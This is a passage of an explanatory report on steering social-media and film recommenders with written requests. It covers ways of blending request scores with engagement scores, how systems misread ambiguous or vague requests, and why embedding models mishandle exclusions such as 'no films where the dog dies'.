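The drawback is that f has to compress the whole request into one list of numbers before it is compared with any item. Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026) found in *Your Prompt Should Do More* that embedding models can fail to follow even simple instructions when a test includes distractors. Further training with distractors improved the models substantially. CTRL-Rec's training may partly protect it from this problem, but it was tested only on films, most of them well known, which would be an easier test than a feed full of new posts.

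Embedding comparisons also produce a ranking even when nothing fits the request. For "Movies with a green ogre", CTRL-Rec returned two *Shrek* films, followed by *Kung Fu Panda*, *Jumanji* and *Hook*. The last three were presumably the nearest films left. To tell users that nothing else matches, a platform needs a minimum score as well as a ranking.

Shape Your Feed scores a whole shortlist in one call. It first describes each post in words, including its topic and details about its creator. It then puts these descriptions and the user's profile into a single prompt, and a specially trained version of Llama 3 8B returns a score for every post. Scores are positive for posts that match an interest and negative for posts that match a dislike. The call takes about 323 milliseconds, but Meta runs much of its ranking work in parallel, and Xu and colleagues report that the steps that determine the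 user's wait took only 0.043% longer in total. They ruled out a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 because it was too slow and needed too much memory.

| Method | Language-model work | Where it is practical |
|---|---|---|
| One call per item | As many calls as there are items, for each request | Very short lists |
| Distilled embeddings (Carroll and colleagues) | One embedding for each request | The whole inventory |
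| Whole list in one call (Xu and colleagues) | One call for each new shortlist, about 323 ms | A shortlist that fits in a prompt |
| Embedded profile (Öncel and colleagues) | 10–13 seconds to write the profile, about 20 ms to embed it | The whole catalogue, up to 31,046 items in their tests |

The times come from different hardware and tasks, so they show only rough orders of magnitude. The long wait in the last row occurs only when the system creates or rewrites a profile. After that, scoring the catalogue takes less than a millisecond. A stored embedding also works for new posts as they arrive, whereas the whole-list method needs another call for each new set. A large platform might reasonably use embeddings to search its inventory and a slower model to check the shortlist.

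### Finding posts to rank

Re-ranking can only reorder what retrieval has fetched. Suppose the person asking for climate policy has mostly watched football and celebrity interviews. Retrieval based on that history might return 500 candidates, of which two are about climate policy. A perfect scorer would put those two at the top, and the third post would be about something else. To the user, the system would seem to follow the request for two posts and then stop.

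CTRL-Rec can avoid this because comparing its embeddings takes little enough compute to cover the whole inventory. Shape Your Feed runs a background search when a request adds a new positive interest to the profile. The search finds matching posts, ranks them with a lightweight model and saves the best ones. The next time the system builds the feed, it adds a sample of the saved posts to the usual candidates. Because the search runs separately, it doesn't delay the feed, but a user who refreshes immediately might not see the results yet.

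For each interest, CLEAR searches for the interest's name and related phrases, for items whose embeddings are close to the interest's, and for items similar to those the user has already engaged with on the subject. A generative model can supply further candidates. A new interest may have no past activity to draw on, so the name and embedding searches supply the first candidates.

Guo and colleagues measured how much this matters in an experiment on Instagram. They randomly assigned users to versions of the system with successively more parts switched off, and counted how often a newly declared interest received a matching video the same day.

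| Part removed, in order | Loss in same-day delivery |
|---|---|
| Higher ranking scores for items that match a new interest | 8.7 percentage points |
| Reserved places near the top of the feed | 11.1 percentage points |
| Retrieval based on the interest | 13.7 percentage points |
| All of these | 33.5 percentage points |

Retrieval contributed the most of any single part, which supports the case against relying on re-ranking alone. But the two parts that affect ranking and placement together contributed more than retrieval, so fetching the right videos was not enough either. The individual figures also depend on the order in which the parts were removed. Retrieval was removed last, when no other part was left to promote the fetched videos, and it might have contributed more if it had been removed first.

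With the full system running, the average user received a matching video the same day for 79.6% of the interests they had just added. Subtracting the 33.5-point gain found in the experiment, which used a slightly different measure, suggests that somewhat under half of new interests would have received one anyway. Counting a single video as a match is also a lenient standard when the user asked for more of something.

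When a user asks to see less of something, the system doesn't need to retrieve extra items, but it does need to interpret the request broadly enough. A filter for "reality TV" might miss a clip labelled only with the programme's name. When Guo and colleagues extended Instagram's filter to rank similar content lower, interests that users had removed reappeared 11.8% less often on the same day.

### Weighing the request against past behaviour

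CTRL-Rec treats the request as one more signal in the weighted sum from the first section:

score(u, i, r) = Σₖ wₖ fₖ(u, i) + w · v(u, i, r)

The first part is the ordinary score, and w is the request weight. The formula combines signals the way platforms already do, so a developer can add the request without rebuilding the rest of the system. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the platform could tune w or let users set it.

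CTRL-Rec blends ranks because adding the raw scores worked less well. The researchers suspect this was because the two sets of scores had very different distributions between 0 and 1. Suppose engagement scores run from 0.01 to 0.05 and request scores from 0.1 to 0.9. Engagement scores then differ by at most 0.04, so with equal weights, any larger difference in request scores decides the order, and the request has almost all the influence. Ranks avoid this because both sets run from 1 to the number of items.

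Ranks, however, discard the size of the gaps between scores. Second place is one step behind first whether the scores were 0.90 and 0.89 or 0.90 and 0.20. An item's rank also depends on what else is in the pool. A developer could instead rescale both sets of scores to a similar spread before adding them. This would preserve more of the gap information, but the developer would need to check the rescaling as the models change.

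Meta's formula for Shape Your Feed blends scores directly:

s = α · request + (1 − α) · engagement

Here α is the share of the weight given to the request. With the same scores, the formula ranks items in the same order as CTRL-Rec's sum with w = α / (1 − α), so an α of 0.5 corresponds to a w of 1, and an α of 0.9 to a w of 9. Before blending, Shape Your Feed removes every post whose request score falls below a threshold, however high its engagement score. TEARS blends embeddings before it scores any items, so it has no separate request score to which a developer could apply such a threshold.

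### Four posts, worked through

In an invented example of these rules, a user asks for "more climate policy news, but nothing depressing", with α set to 0.5 and the threshold to −0.5.

| Post | Engagement score | Request score | Blended score | Final place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Video about wildfire deaths | 0.9 | −0.7 | – | Removed |
| B. New emissions law explained | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 1 |
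| C. Football clip | 0.8 | 0 | 0.40 | 3 |
| D. Country set to miss its climate target | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 2 |

Behaviour alone would give the order A, C, D, B. The threshold removes A, because its score of −0.7 is below −0.5. B's blended score is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65, and the same calculation gives 0.55 for D and 0.40 for C. B, the explainer about the new law, therefore moves from last place to first. The football clip stays in the feed because nothing in the request justified removing it.

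The result depends on α. B overtakes C when

0.9α + 0.4(1 − α) > 0.8(1 − α)

which simplifies to 1.3α > 0.4, or α above about 0.31. D overtakes C at about 0.33. Below 0.25, the order is C, D, B, so a user would see the wildfire video disappear but find football still at the top and the best match for the request at the bottom. A platform could truthfully say that it had taken the request into account, and the user could reasonably feel that it had not.

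The threshold matters most when α is low. At α = 0.2 without the threshold, A would score 0.2 × (−0.7) + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.58 and rank second, behind C at 0.64, even though the user had asked not to see anything depressing. The threshold removes A at every value of α. This suits a firm exclusion, but it also makes scoring errors more serious. If the model wrongly gives a hopeful story about rebuilding after a wildfire a score of −0.6, the user never sees it and has no reason to suspect it existed. A post at −0.49 stays in and can still rank high on engagement.

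The scale of the scores matters as much as α. If the engagement model gave each post a tenth of its score in the table, B would overtake C at an α of about 0.04 instead of 0.31. A developer who replaces the engagement model may therefore change how strongly the feed follows requests, even if α stays the same.

Blending ranks would remove that problem but discard the gaps between scores. By engagement the order is A, C, D, B, and by request score it is the reverse. With equal weights, every post has an average rank of 2.5, so all four tie. Giving slightly more weight to either ranking reproduces that ranking's order exactly. The order would rarely change so abruptly in a pool of thousands, but the example shows how much information the gaps can carry. Rank blending also needs a separate rule for exclusions, because A is still in the list.

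Higher request weights may also change how people use the feed. Guo and colleagues found that Instagram users who had declared an interest liked 11.55% of the recommendations that matched it, compared with 9.90% of other recommendations. But they spent 10% less time on the matching ones and skipped them within three seconds slightly more often. The comparison was not randomised, so the videos may have differed in other ways, but it suggests that a company could choose different request weights depending on whether it counted likes or viewing time.

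### How much is "more"?

The formulas above score each post separately, but "more climate policy news" is partly a request about the whole feed. If 40 posts about climate policy each have a request score of 0.9, they may all outrank every other post, and the user would see almost nothing but climate policy after asking only for more of it.

Lu, Lian and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Controllable Recommendations*, distinguish requests about individual items from requests about the whole list, such as keeping one category below a certain share. They trained a language model to write complete lists of recommendations, and rewarded it for getting the proportions right. When a user wants about a share *m* of *k* items to come from one category, and the list contains *n* of them, that part of the reward is

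1 / log₂(|n − km| + 2)

If a user asks for half of a ten-item list to come from one category, a list with five such items scores 1 / log₂(2) = 1. A list with eight has three too many and scores 1 / log₂(5), about 0.43. No score for a single item could express this, because whether the eighth climate story is welcome depends on the other seven. Having a language model write the whole list is difficult at the scale of a social media feed, and these models sometimes repeated items or recommended ones the user had already seen. It would be simpler to score posts individually and then fill the feed according to a quota.

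CLEAR limits how much it promotes each of a user's interests by keeping a running count of what the user has recently seen on it. A high count reduces further promotion, and as the count fades, the system starts looking for new material on that interest again. The count includes matching videos found by the ordinary recommender, so that the two sources together don't flood the user with videos on one interest. A six-day randomised test compared the earlier daily count with one that updated in real time and limited promotion by a recalibrated amount. The new version cut Meta's measure of flooding by 15.4%.

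This prevents the worst excesses, but the company still chooses the target. For 82.6% of eligible users with a declared interest, matching videos made up at least 5% of their recommendations. That minimum might be plenty for someone with a passing interest in climate policy but far too little for someone who works on it.

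## How a request is misread: ambiguity, vagueness and over-literal interpretation

The request scores in the four-post example already reflect one interpretation of "nothing depressing". The phrase might cover only distressing footage, like the video about wildfire deaths, or bad news of any kind. Post D, about a country set to miss its climate target, is bad news without distressing footage. On the narrow reading, it scores 0.6 and ranks second. On the broad reading, its score could fall to −0.6, below the threshold of −0.5, and the system would remove it.

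Suppose the system reads an exclusion more broadly than the user meant. The user asked for more climate policy news, but now gets one climate story followed by a football clip, and nothing on the screen shows that the system removed a second story. If the system had read the exclusion too narrowly, the user would have seen an unwanted post and could have complained. A platform that learns from complaints will therefore hear almost nothing about the exclusions it read too broadly.

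A system that misreads a request may still carry out its interpretation exactly, so misreading is different from failing to carry out a clear request.

### Where readings diverge

| Source of error | Request | What the user meant | What the system did | How it shows in the feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous word | "More tennis" | Coaching videos to improve their own game | Looked for professional tennis | Match highlights, no coaching |
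| Vague degree | "Less politics" | About half as much | Removed nearly all of it | The user misses a budget vote |
| Scope of "only" | "Only show football posts in Spanish" | Football in Spanish, everything else as before | Showed nothing but Spanish football posts | Friends and other topics vanish |
| Unstated exception | "No US mention" | No American politics or celebrities | Removed every post that mentions the country | A friend's move to Chicago never appears |
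| Duration | "Something light, please" | Tonight, after a bad day | Saved a permanent preference | Sitcom clips crowd out documentaries for weeks |
| Goal for the whole feed | "A range of political views" | Posts from different sides | Scored each post for how many views it covers | Many round-ups, hardly any committed argument |

The two meanings of the tennis request come from *Let Me Clarify* (Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026), a paper on turning loose descriptions into something a computer can measure. Recommenders can sometimes learn which meaning a person has in mind. *Discovering Personalized Semantics for Soft Attributes in Recommender Systems* (Göpfert, Haig and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes words that people use in different senses from words that they use in the same sense but apply to different degrees. Its method can link different senses of a word to different users,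 so "funny" need not mean slapstick for everyone. For "more tennis", a history of watching coaching videos would be a good clue, but viewing history would not help with someone who took up the game last week.

Vague words instead lack a clear boundary. The meaning of "less politics" is clear, but if 40% of last week's posts were political, then 30%, 20% and 5% would all be less. Balog, Radlinski and Karatzoglou (2021) provide the best evidence on such words in recommendation, in *On Interpretation and Measurement of Soft Attributes for Recommendation*. They took 60 descriptions that people had used in conversations about films, such as "violent" and "predictable". For "violent", for example, raters sorted about ten films they had seen into those less violent than a reference film, about as violent, or more violent.

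Agreement between raters ranged from 0.96 for "scary" to 0.77 for "overrated". The published formula gives a pair of films a score of 0.5 even when two raters put it in opposite orders, so raters choosing at random would average about 0.75. This means people nearly always agreed about which film was scarier, but agreed about which was more overrated little more often than they would by chance.

Even for "scary", the agreement is about which films are scarier, not how scary each one is. Two people can agree that one film is more violent than another and disagree about whether either is too violent to watch. Balog and colleagues suggest that someone who asks for something "less violent" than a very violent film should probably not get films with no violence at all. Raters in their study put about a third of the films in the "about the same" group, which could help a developer decide how big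 a difference must be for a user to notice it. A request about a feed is harder to satisfy than one about a film because there is no reference item. "Less politics" presumably means less than the user has been seeing, so the system needs a record of what it has shown them.

Requests containing words like "not", "only" and "and" are easy to misread because it is often unclear which other words they apply to. Suppose that out of 100 posts, 20 are sad, 30 are political and 10 are both. "Nothing sad and political" could remove the 10 posts that are both or the 40 that are either. The way a system stores requests may determine which reading it uses, even if nobody intended that. If a profile lists dislikes separately, "sad" and "political" become two entries, and the user loses 40 posts.

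Duration is easy to overlook because people seldom mention it. Xu and colleagues observe that users often mix immediate goals, such as "fewer political reels", with long-term interests, such as "more cooking". Neither phrase includes a duration. Threads applies every request for three days, which will be too long for one made on a bad evening and too short for a lasting dislike. These errors also surface late, so by the time the sitcom clips have become tiresome, the user may not connect them with a sentence they typed three weeks ago.

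Scoring items one at a time, as Carroll and colleagues do, can also misread a goal for the whole feed. If someone who watches only romantic comedies asks for more variety, each of ten Korean thrillers would differ from what they usually watch, but a list of all ten would be monotonous.

### Grice and the over-literal reader

People handle most of these gaps without noticing. The philosopher Paul Grice explained how in "Logic and Conversation" (1975). Listeners assume that a speaker is cooperating, which includes giving as much information as the purpose requires, saying what they believe to be true, being relevant and being clear. When the literal meaning does not fit that assumption, listeners look for one that does. Grice called this inferred meaning an implicature.

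Much of this reasoning depends on what the speaker could have said instead. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, give the example "some of the apples are red". Most people take this to mean that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. "Less politics" works the same way. Someone who wanted none could have written "no politics", so the choice of "less" is a reason to leave some in. Balog and colleagues reached the same conclusion about violent films.

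An over-literal reading follows the wording of a request even where it departs from the intent. One Bonsai participant asked for their usual timeline "without any US mention". El Malki and colleagues explain that this person wanted to avoid US-centric topics that did not interest them. A filter that enforced the sentence exactly would also hide a friend's news about a job in Chicago and a paper by a colleague at an American university. The participant listed no exceptions, but a human assistant would have inferred them. People leave exceptions out because there are too many to think of and they expect a sensible listener to supply them.

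Literal interpretation has the advantage of being predictable, so users can work out in advance what the filter will hide. It is also what some users want. A person who has recently stopped drinking and writes "no mention of alcohol" may want even a friend's wedding toast hidden. Another user might make a similar request without meaning it literally, and the difference lies in their reasons. A system can use a stated reason to determine when to be strict, which is an argument for encouraging users to give one.

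### Reading in too much

A system that fills gaps in a request will sometimes add things the user never meant. Semantic expansion in Shape Your Feed deliberately goes beyond the user's words, which often helps because users don't have to list every subtopic. But a novelist who asks for posts about baby names to find a name for a character might get months of pregnancy advice. When the system expands a dislike, it hides more than the user asked it to. If "less football" becomes "less sport", the user also loses tennis, and is no more likely to notice than with post D.

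A system can easily fill a gap in a request with a stereotype. In the example of the Letterboxd user's film night for PhD students who like science fiction, a system could correctly treat "science fiction" as a taste but misread "PhDs", perhaps choosing slow, difficult films on the assumption that academics like them, when the friends might have wanted a comedy like *Galaxy Quest*. This error seems likely because language models learn from ordinary text, which contains many generalisations about what students, mothers or pensioners enjoy. None of the recommender studies described so far measured how often it happens.

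In CLEAR, Guo and colleagues require each inferred interest to be supported by the user's own activity, which also guards against stereotypes. This requirement helps little with a new request, which may have no related activity. Grice's test for an implicature is more useful there. The listener must be able to work out the implicature, and the speaker must be able to expect the listener to do so. The Bonsai participant could reasonably expect anyone to see that a friend's new job was not the target, but the novelist could not have expected anyone to take "baby names" as a sign of pregnancy.

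### Instructions as evidence about a goal

Researchers in AI alignment have turned this kind of reasoning into mathematics. They treat an instruction as evidence about what a person wants, and not as a definition of it. In Bayesian form,

P(goal | request, situation) ∝ P(request | goal, situation) × P(goal | situation)

The left side is the probability of a goal given the user's request. The first term on the right is the probability that someone with that goal would make that request, and the second is the probability of the goal before the request.

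Suppose that half of the people who might complain about politics want less of it and the other half want none. Of those who want less, 80% would write "less politics", compared with only 20% of those who want none, because most of them would write "no politics". The probability that a user who writes "less politics" wants to keep some is then 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8. If people write more loosely, and 60% of those who want none would also write "less politics", the probability falls to about 0.57. If the only control is a "Show less" button, the probability stays at 0.5, because both groups press it when they have no alternative.

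Hadfield-Menell and colleagues developed this idea for reward functions, the formulas that score outcomes for an AI agent. In their example, an engineer writes a reward function for a robot that will cross grass and dirt, but the robot later meets lava, which the engineer never considered. A robot that follows the formula literally drives straight through, because the formula has no penalty for lava. With inverse reward design, the robot infers which true goals would have made this formula a good choice in the places the engineer had in mind. Those places had no lava, so a goal that forbids lava fits as well as one that ignores it. The missing penalty is therefore no evidence that lava is safe, and a cautious robot goes round it.

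Users also write requests with particular situations in mind. Someone might type "no football" in January to escape transfer gossip, and in July their country reaches its first World Cup final. The request gives little evidence of whether they want to see the final, because they weren't thinking about it when they wrote it. The cautious choice is less obvious here than in the robot's case. Going round the lava delays the robot by a few seconds, but hiding the final may be the mistake that caution is meant to prevent.

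*Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin and colleagues, 2022) applied similar reasoning to ordinary sentences about flights. The model estimates a traveller's preferences from their words and the available flights, using one component that predicts how a listener would act on the words and another that predicts what a speaker with given preferences would say. The researchers generated preferences at random and had people express them in language, so they knew the true goal behind each sentence, which is rare in tests of recommenders. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) used a language model to turn descriptions from the same data, such as "american or delta prefered", into structured preferences.

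In *How to Talk So AI Will Learn* (2022), Sumers and colleagues distinguished instructions, which specify what to do ("hide videos of wildfires"), from descriptions, which convey what the speaker values ("disaster footage keeps me awake"). They found that instructions work better when an agent has little freedom, and descriptions work better when it must handle new situations independently. New posts enter a feed every hour, which favours descriptions. The example description would also cover footage of next month's floods, without affecting post D.

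### How well the assumptions fit people using a feed

This kind of reasoning depends on an accurate model of the speaker. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains that the original method treats the designer's options, and the agent's behavior under the chosen option, as known. The method also assumes that the designer chose nearly as well as possible. An engineer testing a robot may come close to meeting these assumptions, but a person typing a request into a feed can choose from limitless sentences and usually doesn't know how the ranking works.

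On Grice's reasoning, a detail that a speaker leaves out probably did not matter much to them. The Bonsai study shows how this inference can mislead. One participant felt uncomfortable giving too many instructions, and held back, because they doubted that language models could keep the topics apart. Another guessed that their description would end up inside a prompt and worried about how to phrase it. In both cases, the participant's wording partly reflected how they thought the system worked.

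The formula also assumes that the user has a definite goal. Holter and colleagues doubt this for many descriptions, because people may not discover which distinctions matter to them until they see their words applied. Someone who asks for "nothing depressing" may never have considered stories like post D. Inference cannot recover an answer that the user has not yet formed, though the user could probably give one if asked.

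Lin and colleagues treated all preferences as equally likely at first, which was correct because they had drawn them at random. A platform would more likely base its starting probabilities on past behaviour. That would help it interpret a request like "more tennis", but it would count against any request meant to break with the past.

Despite these problems, keeping several readings in play can prevent the worst errors. If *p* is the probability that "depressing" includes ordinary bad news, the average request score of post D is

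0.6(1 − p) − 0.6p = 0.6 − 1.2p

This stays above the threshold of −0.5 unless *p* is more than about 0.92. With equal weights for request and engagement, D ranks above the football clip when *p* is below 0.25 and below it when *p* is between 0.25 and 0.92. At *p* = 0.5, the system would show D in third place, where the user can see it and react. If the system instead acted only on the broad reading at *p* = 0.6, it would remove D.

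### What language models do when an instruction is unclear

A system can average over readings only if it detects that a request has more than one. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that language models often act as if there were only one, though almost all of this work concerns programming and question answering.

Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested the common assumption that a model will interpret an unclear task differently on different attempts. They used 378 short Python exercises in versions that were ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B each wrote ten programs for every task. The researchers ran the programs on the same inputs and counted two programs as one interpretation if their results always matched.

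For 50% to 73% of the unclear tasks, depending on the model and the type of flaw, all ten programs behaved identically, and often they were all wrong. One exercise was to find the largest value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude kept returning the largest number of any kind, but the exercise's author wanted the largest whole number.

| Version of the exercises | Tasks where GPT-4.1-mini gave the same wrong interpretation ten times |
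|---|---|
| Original wording | 11% |
| Ambiguous | 23% |
| Incomplete | 32% |
| Contradictory | 50% |

"Wrong" here means different from what the original author intended. The figures show that a consistent answer is poor evidence of a correct interpretation. If a developer ran a scoring model on post D ten times and got −0.6 each time, the result would show how the model interprets "depressing" but not what the user means by it. The figures do not show that models interpret text worse than people do, since a human programmer with the same text might well have made the same guess.

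The unclear wording lowered Claude's success rate on the first attempt by about 36 percentage points on the ambiguous exercises, but by only 5 and 2 points on two other collections of tasks, whose descriptions include examples of inputs and correct outputs. The collections differ in other ways too, so the examples may not explain the whole gap. Still, the result supports letting users show the system a few posts they liked or disliked, as several Bonsai users wanted to do.

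Models seem to recognise ambiguity more often than their answers show. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous, averaging about four possible meanings each. Most models identified 60–80% of the ambiguous questions when asked whether a question was ambiguous. But when given only the questions, the models answered more than 95% of the time. Even the models that most often asked what the user meant did so for only about 5% of ambiguous questions. The newest model tested was GPT-4.1, so current models may behave differently.

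In that study, giving the models relevant background passages made them even less likely to ask for clarification, apparently because a question looks clear once an answer is at hand. A recommender could have the same problem, since it always has posts at hand. The models also overlooked ambiguity about how broad or narrow an answer should be, which people often noticed. A request for "local news", for example, could mean news about the street, the city or the region.

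*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) studied agents' actions rather than their answers, using 69 kinds of task involved in running computer systems. It varied how clearly the instruction stated the aim, identified the target and signalled how much damage a mistake could do. When agents acted on the wrong thing, an unclear target was the main cause. Signs that a mistake could do serious damage had only a weak effect on their behaviour. If recommenders behave similarly, a system might be no more careful about permanently excluding something than about choosing the order of tonight's recommendations.

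Requests about a feed often have unclear targets because people point at things instead of naming them. Someone who types "fewer of these" under a photo of a puppy in a football shirt could mean puppies or football. A benchmark described in *IntentLens* (2026) tested whether models could use an image to work out what an ambiguous sentence meant. Models succeeded 53% of the time and people 89%.

A developer who wants to detect unclear requests can ask a model for possible interpretations directly, instead of waiting for its answers to differ. Holter and colleagues use this approach to estimate softness, their term for the extent to which a description allows several valid interpretations. A model writes ten ways of applying the description, and the system measures how different they are. The researchers also asked people to interpret or rate 50 descriptions of school essays, such as "the ideas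 should be well argued". Descriptions that people rated as softer received more distinct interpretations from others (a correlation of 0.73, where 1 is a perfect match in ranking). The automatic estimate matched the human ratings about equally well, at 0.74.

The measure has two limits. Individual raters often disagreed about how soft a description was, though their averages were informative. A request can also have many readings that make no difference to the feed. The reading of "nothing depressing" matters for post D, but if today's candidates were all football clips and recipes, every reading would give the same ranking. It would be sensible to compare the rankings that different readings produce and treat a request as a problem only when those rankings differ.

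### What recommender studies have not measured

In their survey of trustworthy recommendation, Wang and colleagues describe ambiguity as a basic obstacle to controlling recommenders with language. They also say that small changes in wording can alter the results, which makes it hard for users to learn what a phrase will do. But there is very little evidence on how often recommenders misread people, and none of the recommender studies covered here compared a system's interpretation of free-text requests with what users said they had meant.

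Balog and colleagues come closest, but they studied only how people apply short descriptions, such as "violent" and "unique story", to films. In the Bonsai study, seven annotators each judged 60 posts from the feeds against the written prompts. They rated 70% as relevant or better and 16% as not relevant, and said that another 7% should have been excluded. These figures measure how well the posts fitted the wording, so an annotator who took "no US mention" literally would have approved of a feed that hid the friend's move to Chicago. The annotators also saw only posts that had reached the feeds, so they could not identify any that the system had wrongly removed.

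To keep the comparison clean, Xu and colleagues limited Meta's large live test of Shape Your Feed to feedback options that users could tap, which a language model had written to suit each post. Users chose these over fixed options such as "spam" about three-quarters of the time, which suggests that people like having specific reasons to choose from. But users did not write their own requests, so the test provides no evidence of how systems misread them.

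## Clear requests that are not carried out, and how to test for them

The request "No films where the dog dies" is clear, so a recommender that responds with *Marley & Me*, in which the dog dies, has failed to carry it out. The software may have matched "dog dies" without applying "no", lacked information about how the film ends, or used a language model that refused to deal with the subject. Some other clear requests, such as one for posts by people who live nearby, may need data the system does not have. These failures look alike to the user, but each needs a different fix.

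### Ninety-four requests about films

*SteerEval*, published in January 2026, tested clear requests on an unusually wide range of subjects. Of the 94 film tags it used, 19 were genres and 75 were content warnings from Does the Dog Die, a website where people vote on whether a film contains something that might upset a viewer. A warning applied to a film if more than 75% of the votes were yes. The researchers therefore had correct answers to check recommendations against, which most tests of written requests lack.

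For each tag, the researchers took ten MovieLens users and had a language model write a profile of each user's taste from 50 films that user had rated. The system ranked 100 films for each user, 50 with the tag and 50 without. The researchers then added a sentence to the profile, such as "The user does not want to see movies where the dog dies", and the system ranked the same 100 films again.

To measure the change, they used a tag-based version of a statistic called AUC, which is the share of all pairs of one tagged and one untagged film in which the tagged film ranks higher. Suppose a list has two films with a dog's death (D) and two without (S). If the order is D, S, D, S, the D film is ahead in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. If the order becomes S, D, D, S after the request, the D film is ahead in two pairs, so the AUC is 0.5. The change is −0.25, and someone avoiding these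 films wants a negative change. In a list with 50 films of each kind, a change of 0.02 moves the tagged films by one place on average.

| Ranking method | Asked for more | Asked for less |
|---|---|---|
| Language model scores each film | +0.0476 (up 2.4 places) | −0.0266 (down 1.3 places) |
| Embedding similarity | +0.0636 (up 3.2 places) | +0.0473 (up 2.4 places) |

Language-model scoring moved films in the right direction on average. Requests for more of a tag raised the tagged films for 89 of the 94 tags, but requests for less lowered them for only 76, so 18 requests to avoid something had no effect or the opposite effect. The average shifts were also tiny. If the films had started in random order, a perfect response to "does not want" would have moved the tagged films down by 25 places, but the system moved them down by only 1.3, which few people would notice.

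Embedding similarity did better than the language model when users asked for more of something, but it showed them more of what they wanted to avoid when they asked for less.

Even with the language model, success at "more" did not guarantee success at "less" for the same tag. War films rose more than any other genre when more were requested (+0.1452), but were among the three genres that fell least when fewer were requested (−0.0230). Having a language model rewrite the whole profile lowered unwanted tags by 0.0379, compared with 0.0266 for adding a sentence at the end. The researchers suggest that a rewrite removes statements that conflict with the new request. Adding a sentence that rules out romance, for example, would leave any earlier praise for love stories in the profile.

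### Why mentioning a subject attracts it

An embedding places texts about similar subjects close together, so it places a request to avoid dog deaths near texts about dog deaths. Suppose each embedding has two numbers, one for adventure and one for dog deaths. A profile that mentions only adventure is (1, 0). An adventure film in which no dog dies is also (1, 0), and one in which a dog dies is (0.8, 0.6). The dot product with the profile is 1 for the first film and 0.8 for the second.

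The user now adds that they don't want to see dogs die. If the embedding reflects the subject but misses the word "not", the profile moves to (0.8, 0.6). The safe film's score drops to 0.8, and the score of the film the user wanted to avoid rises to 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. The profile's second number would have to become negative for the request to be carried out. At (0.8, −0.6), the safe film would score 0.8 and the other 0.28.

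*Omni-Embed-Audio* (2026) isolated this effect in searches for sound recordings by comparing requests like "male speech without a female voice" with requests for only "male speech". All four models tested separated the wanted recording from the unwanted one less well when the request included the exclusion, which narrowed the average gap in rank between the two by 20 to 36 places, depending on the model.

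Text embedding models from OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen series have the same weakness. *E-SENS* (Kim, Myung and Han, 2026) tested four of them on 3,452 queries with an exclusion, such as "location of Friday Harbor Airport without bringing up Dayton International Airport". The models ranked the document the user had asked to avoid in the top five results for 73% to 89% of the queries. The collection always contained such a document, so the rate for ordinary requests to a feed could be quite different.

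Kim and colleagues also tested a repair that leaves the embedding model unchanged. A language model picks out the excluded subject, and the system subtracts each item's similarity to that subject:

score(item) = sim(item, request) − β · sim(item, excluded subject)

In the film example, the excluded subject is (0, 1). The safe film's score stays at 0.8 and the other film's becomes 1 − 0.6β, so the safe film ranks higher once β exceeds one third. In the experiment, setting β to 0.3 cut the share of queries with the excluded document in the top five to between 39% and 54%, and the models found the right document almost as often as before. With β at 1, the excluded document appeared only about 3% of the time, but the share of queries for which the models found the right document fell from about 94% to around 80%.

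Some of those losses came from documents that mentioned the excluded subject only in passing, such as a suitable film's page that listed an excluded actor. The method also penalized documents on closely related subjects. A feed that used it to remove football might lose a friend's wedding post that mentions the match on television, or a post about rugby.

Training on requests that include exclusions can also help. CTRL-Rec trained its embedding models this way, whereas *SteerEval* used a general-purpose model. When Carroll and colleagues asked CTRL-Rec for films with the vibe of *Her* "but not about AI", the top five included *Garden State* and *Lars and the Real Girl*, and none was about AI. The researchers selected this single example, so it shows that the method can work but not how often it does.

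### Larger models and slower methods

The language model in *SteerEval* was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. Newer and larger models handle negation much better, although most of the evidence comes from search. The NevIR benchmark uses pairs of documents that are nearly identical except for a negation, such as whether a box is locked or unlocked. Each pair comes with two queries, one matching each document. A model has to rank the documents correctly for both queries, which would happen 25% of the time by chance. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) found that a small Llama 3.1 model performed close to chance, while GPT-4o scored 70.1% and o3-mini 77%, both below human performance. Today's best models are far stronger than either and probably make fewer of these mistakes.

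A platform can't run its most capable model on every post for every user, so results for cheaper models still matter. *Preference Is Not Position* (Bian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on NevIR documents mixed with other search results.

| Method | Correct order for a single query (chance: 50%) | Correct for both queries in a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted mix of search scores, mostly from embeddings | 52.3% | 10.8% |
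| BGE, a small model that reads the query and document together | 69.8% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, a language model that reasons before grading | 77.5% | 59.0% |

In the last two rows, the slower model re-ranked only the top 20 results, which supports keeping such a model for checking the shortlist.

Many of Qwen's remaining errors came from its coarse grading scale. It graded each document from 0 to 4, and for 27% of the queries it gave both documents the same grade, usually the highest. The system then fell back on the mostly embedding-based order, and these ties accounted for 61% of the remaining errors. CTRL-Rec instead averages the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. This would break many of the ties, but it would help only if the model gave the better document a higher probability of a good rating.

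Recommenders can mishandle negation in an item's text even when the request contains none. In *Coverage Under Contradiction* (2026), Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues edited documents to support the opposite of an original claim. For example, they changed a statement that a child's white blood cell count returns to normal to say that it often stays high. Two recent embedding models scored the original above the edited version in only 56% and 52% of pairs, while an older method that matches words did so in 69%. The queries covered whole topics, so both versions could be relevant. Still, if two reviews differ only in whether the dog survives, a recommender that uses embeddings may barely distinguish them.

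Developers can train models on examples of negation, but the type of negation matters. Van den Elsen and colleagues found that training on negation in documents did not reliably improve performance on queries with exclusions, or vice versa. Only a model that processed the query and document together improved on both.

### Facts the system does not have

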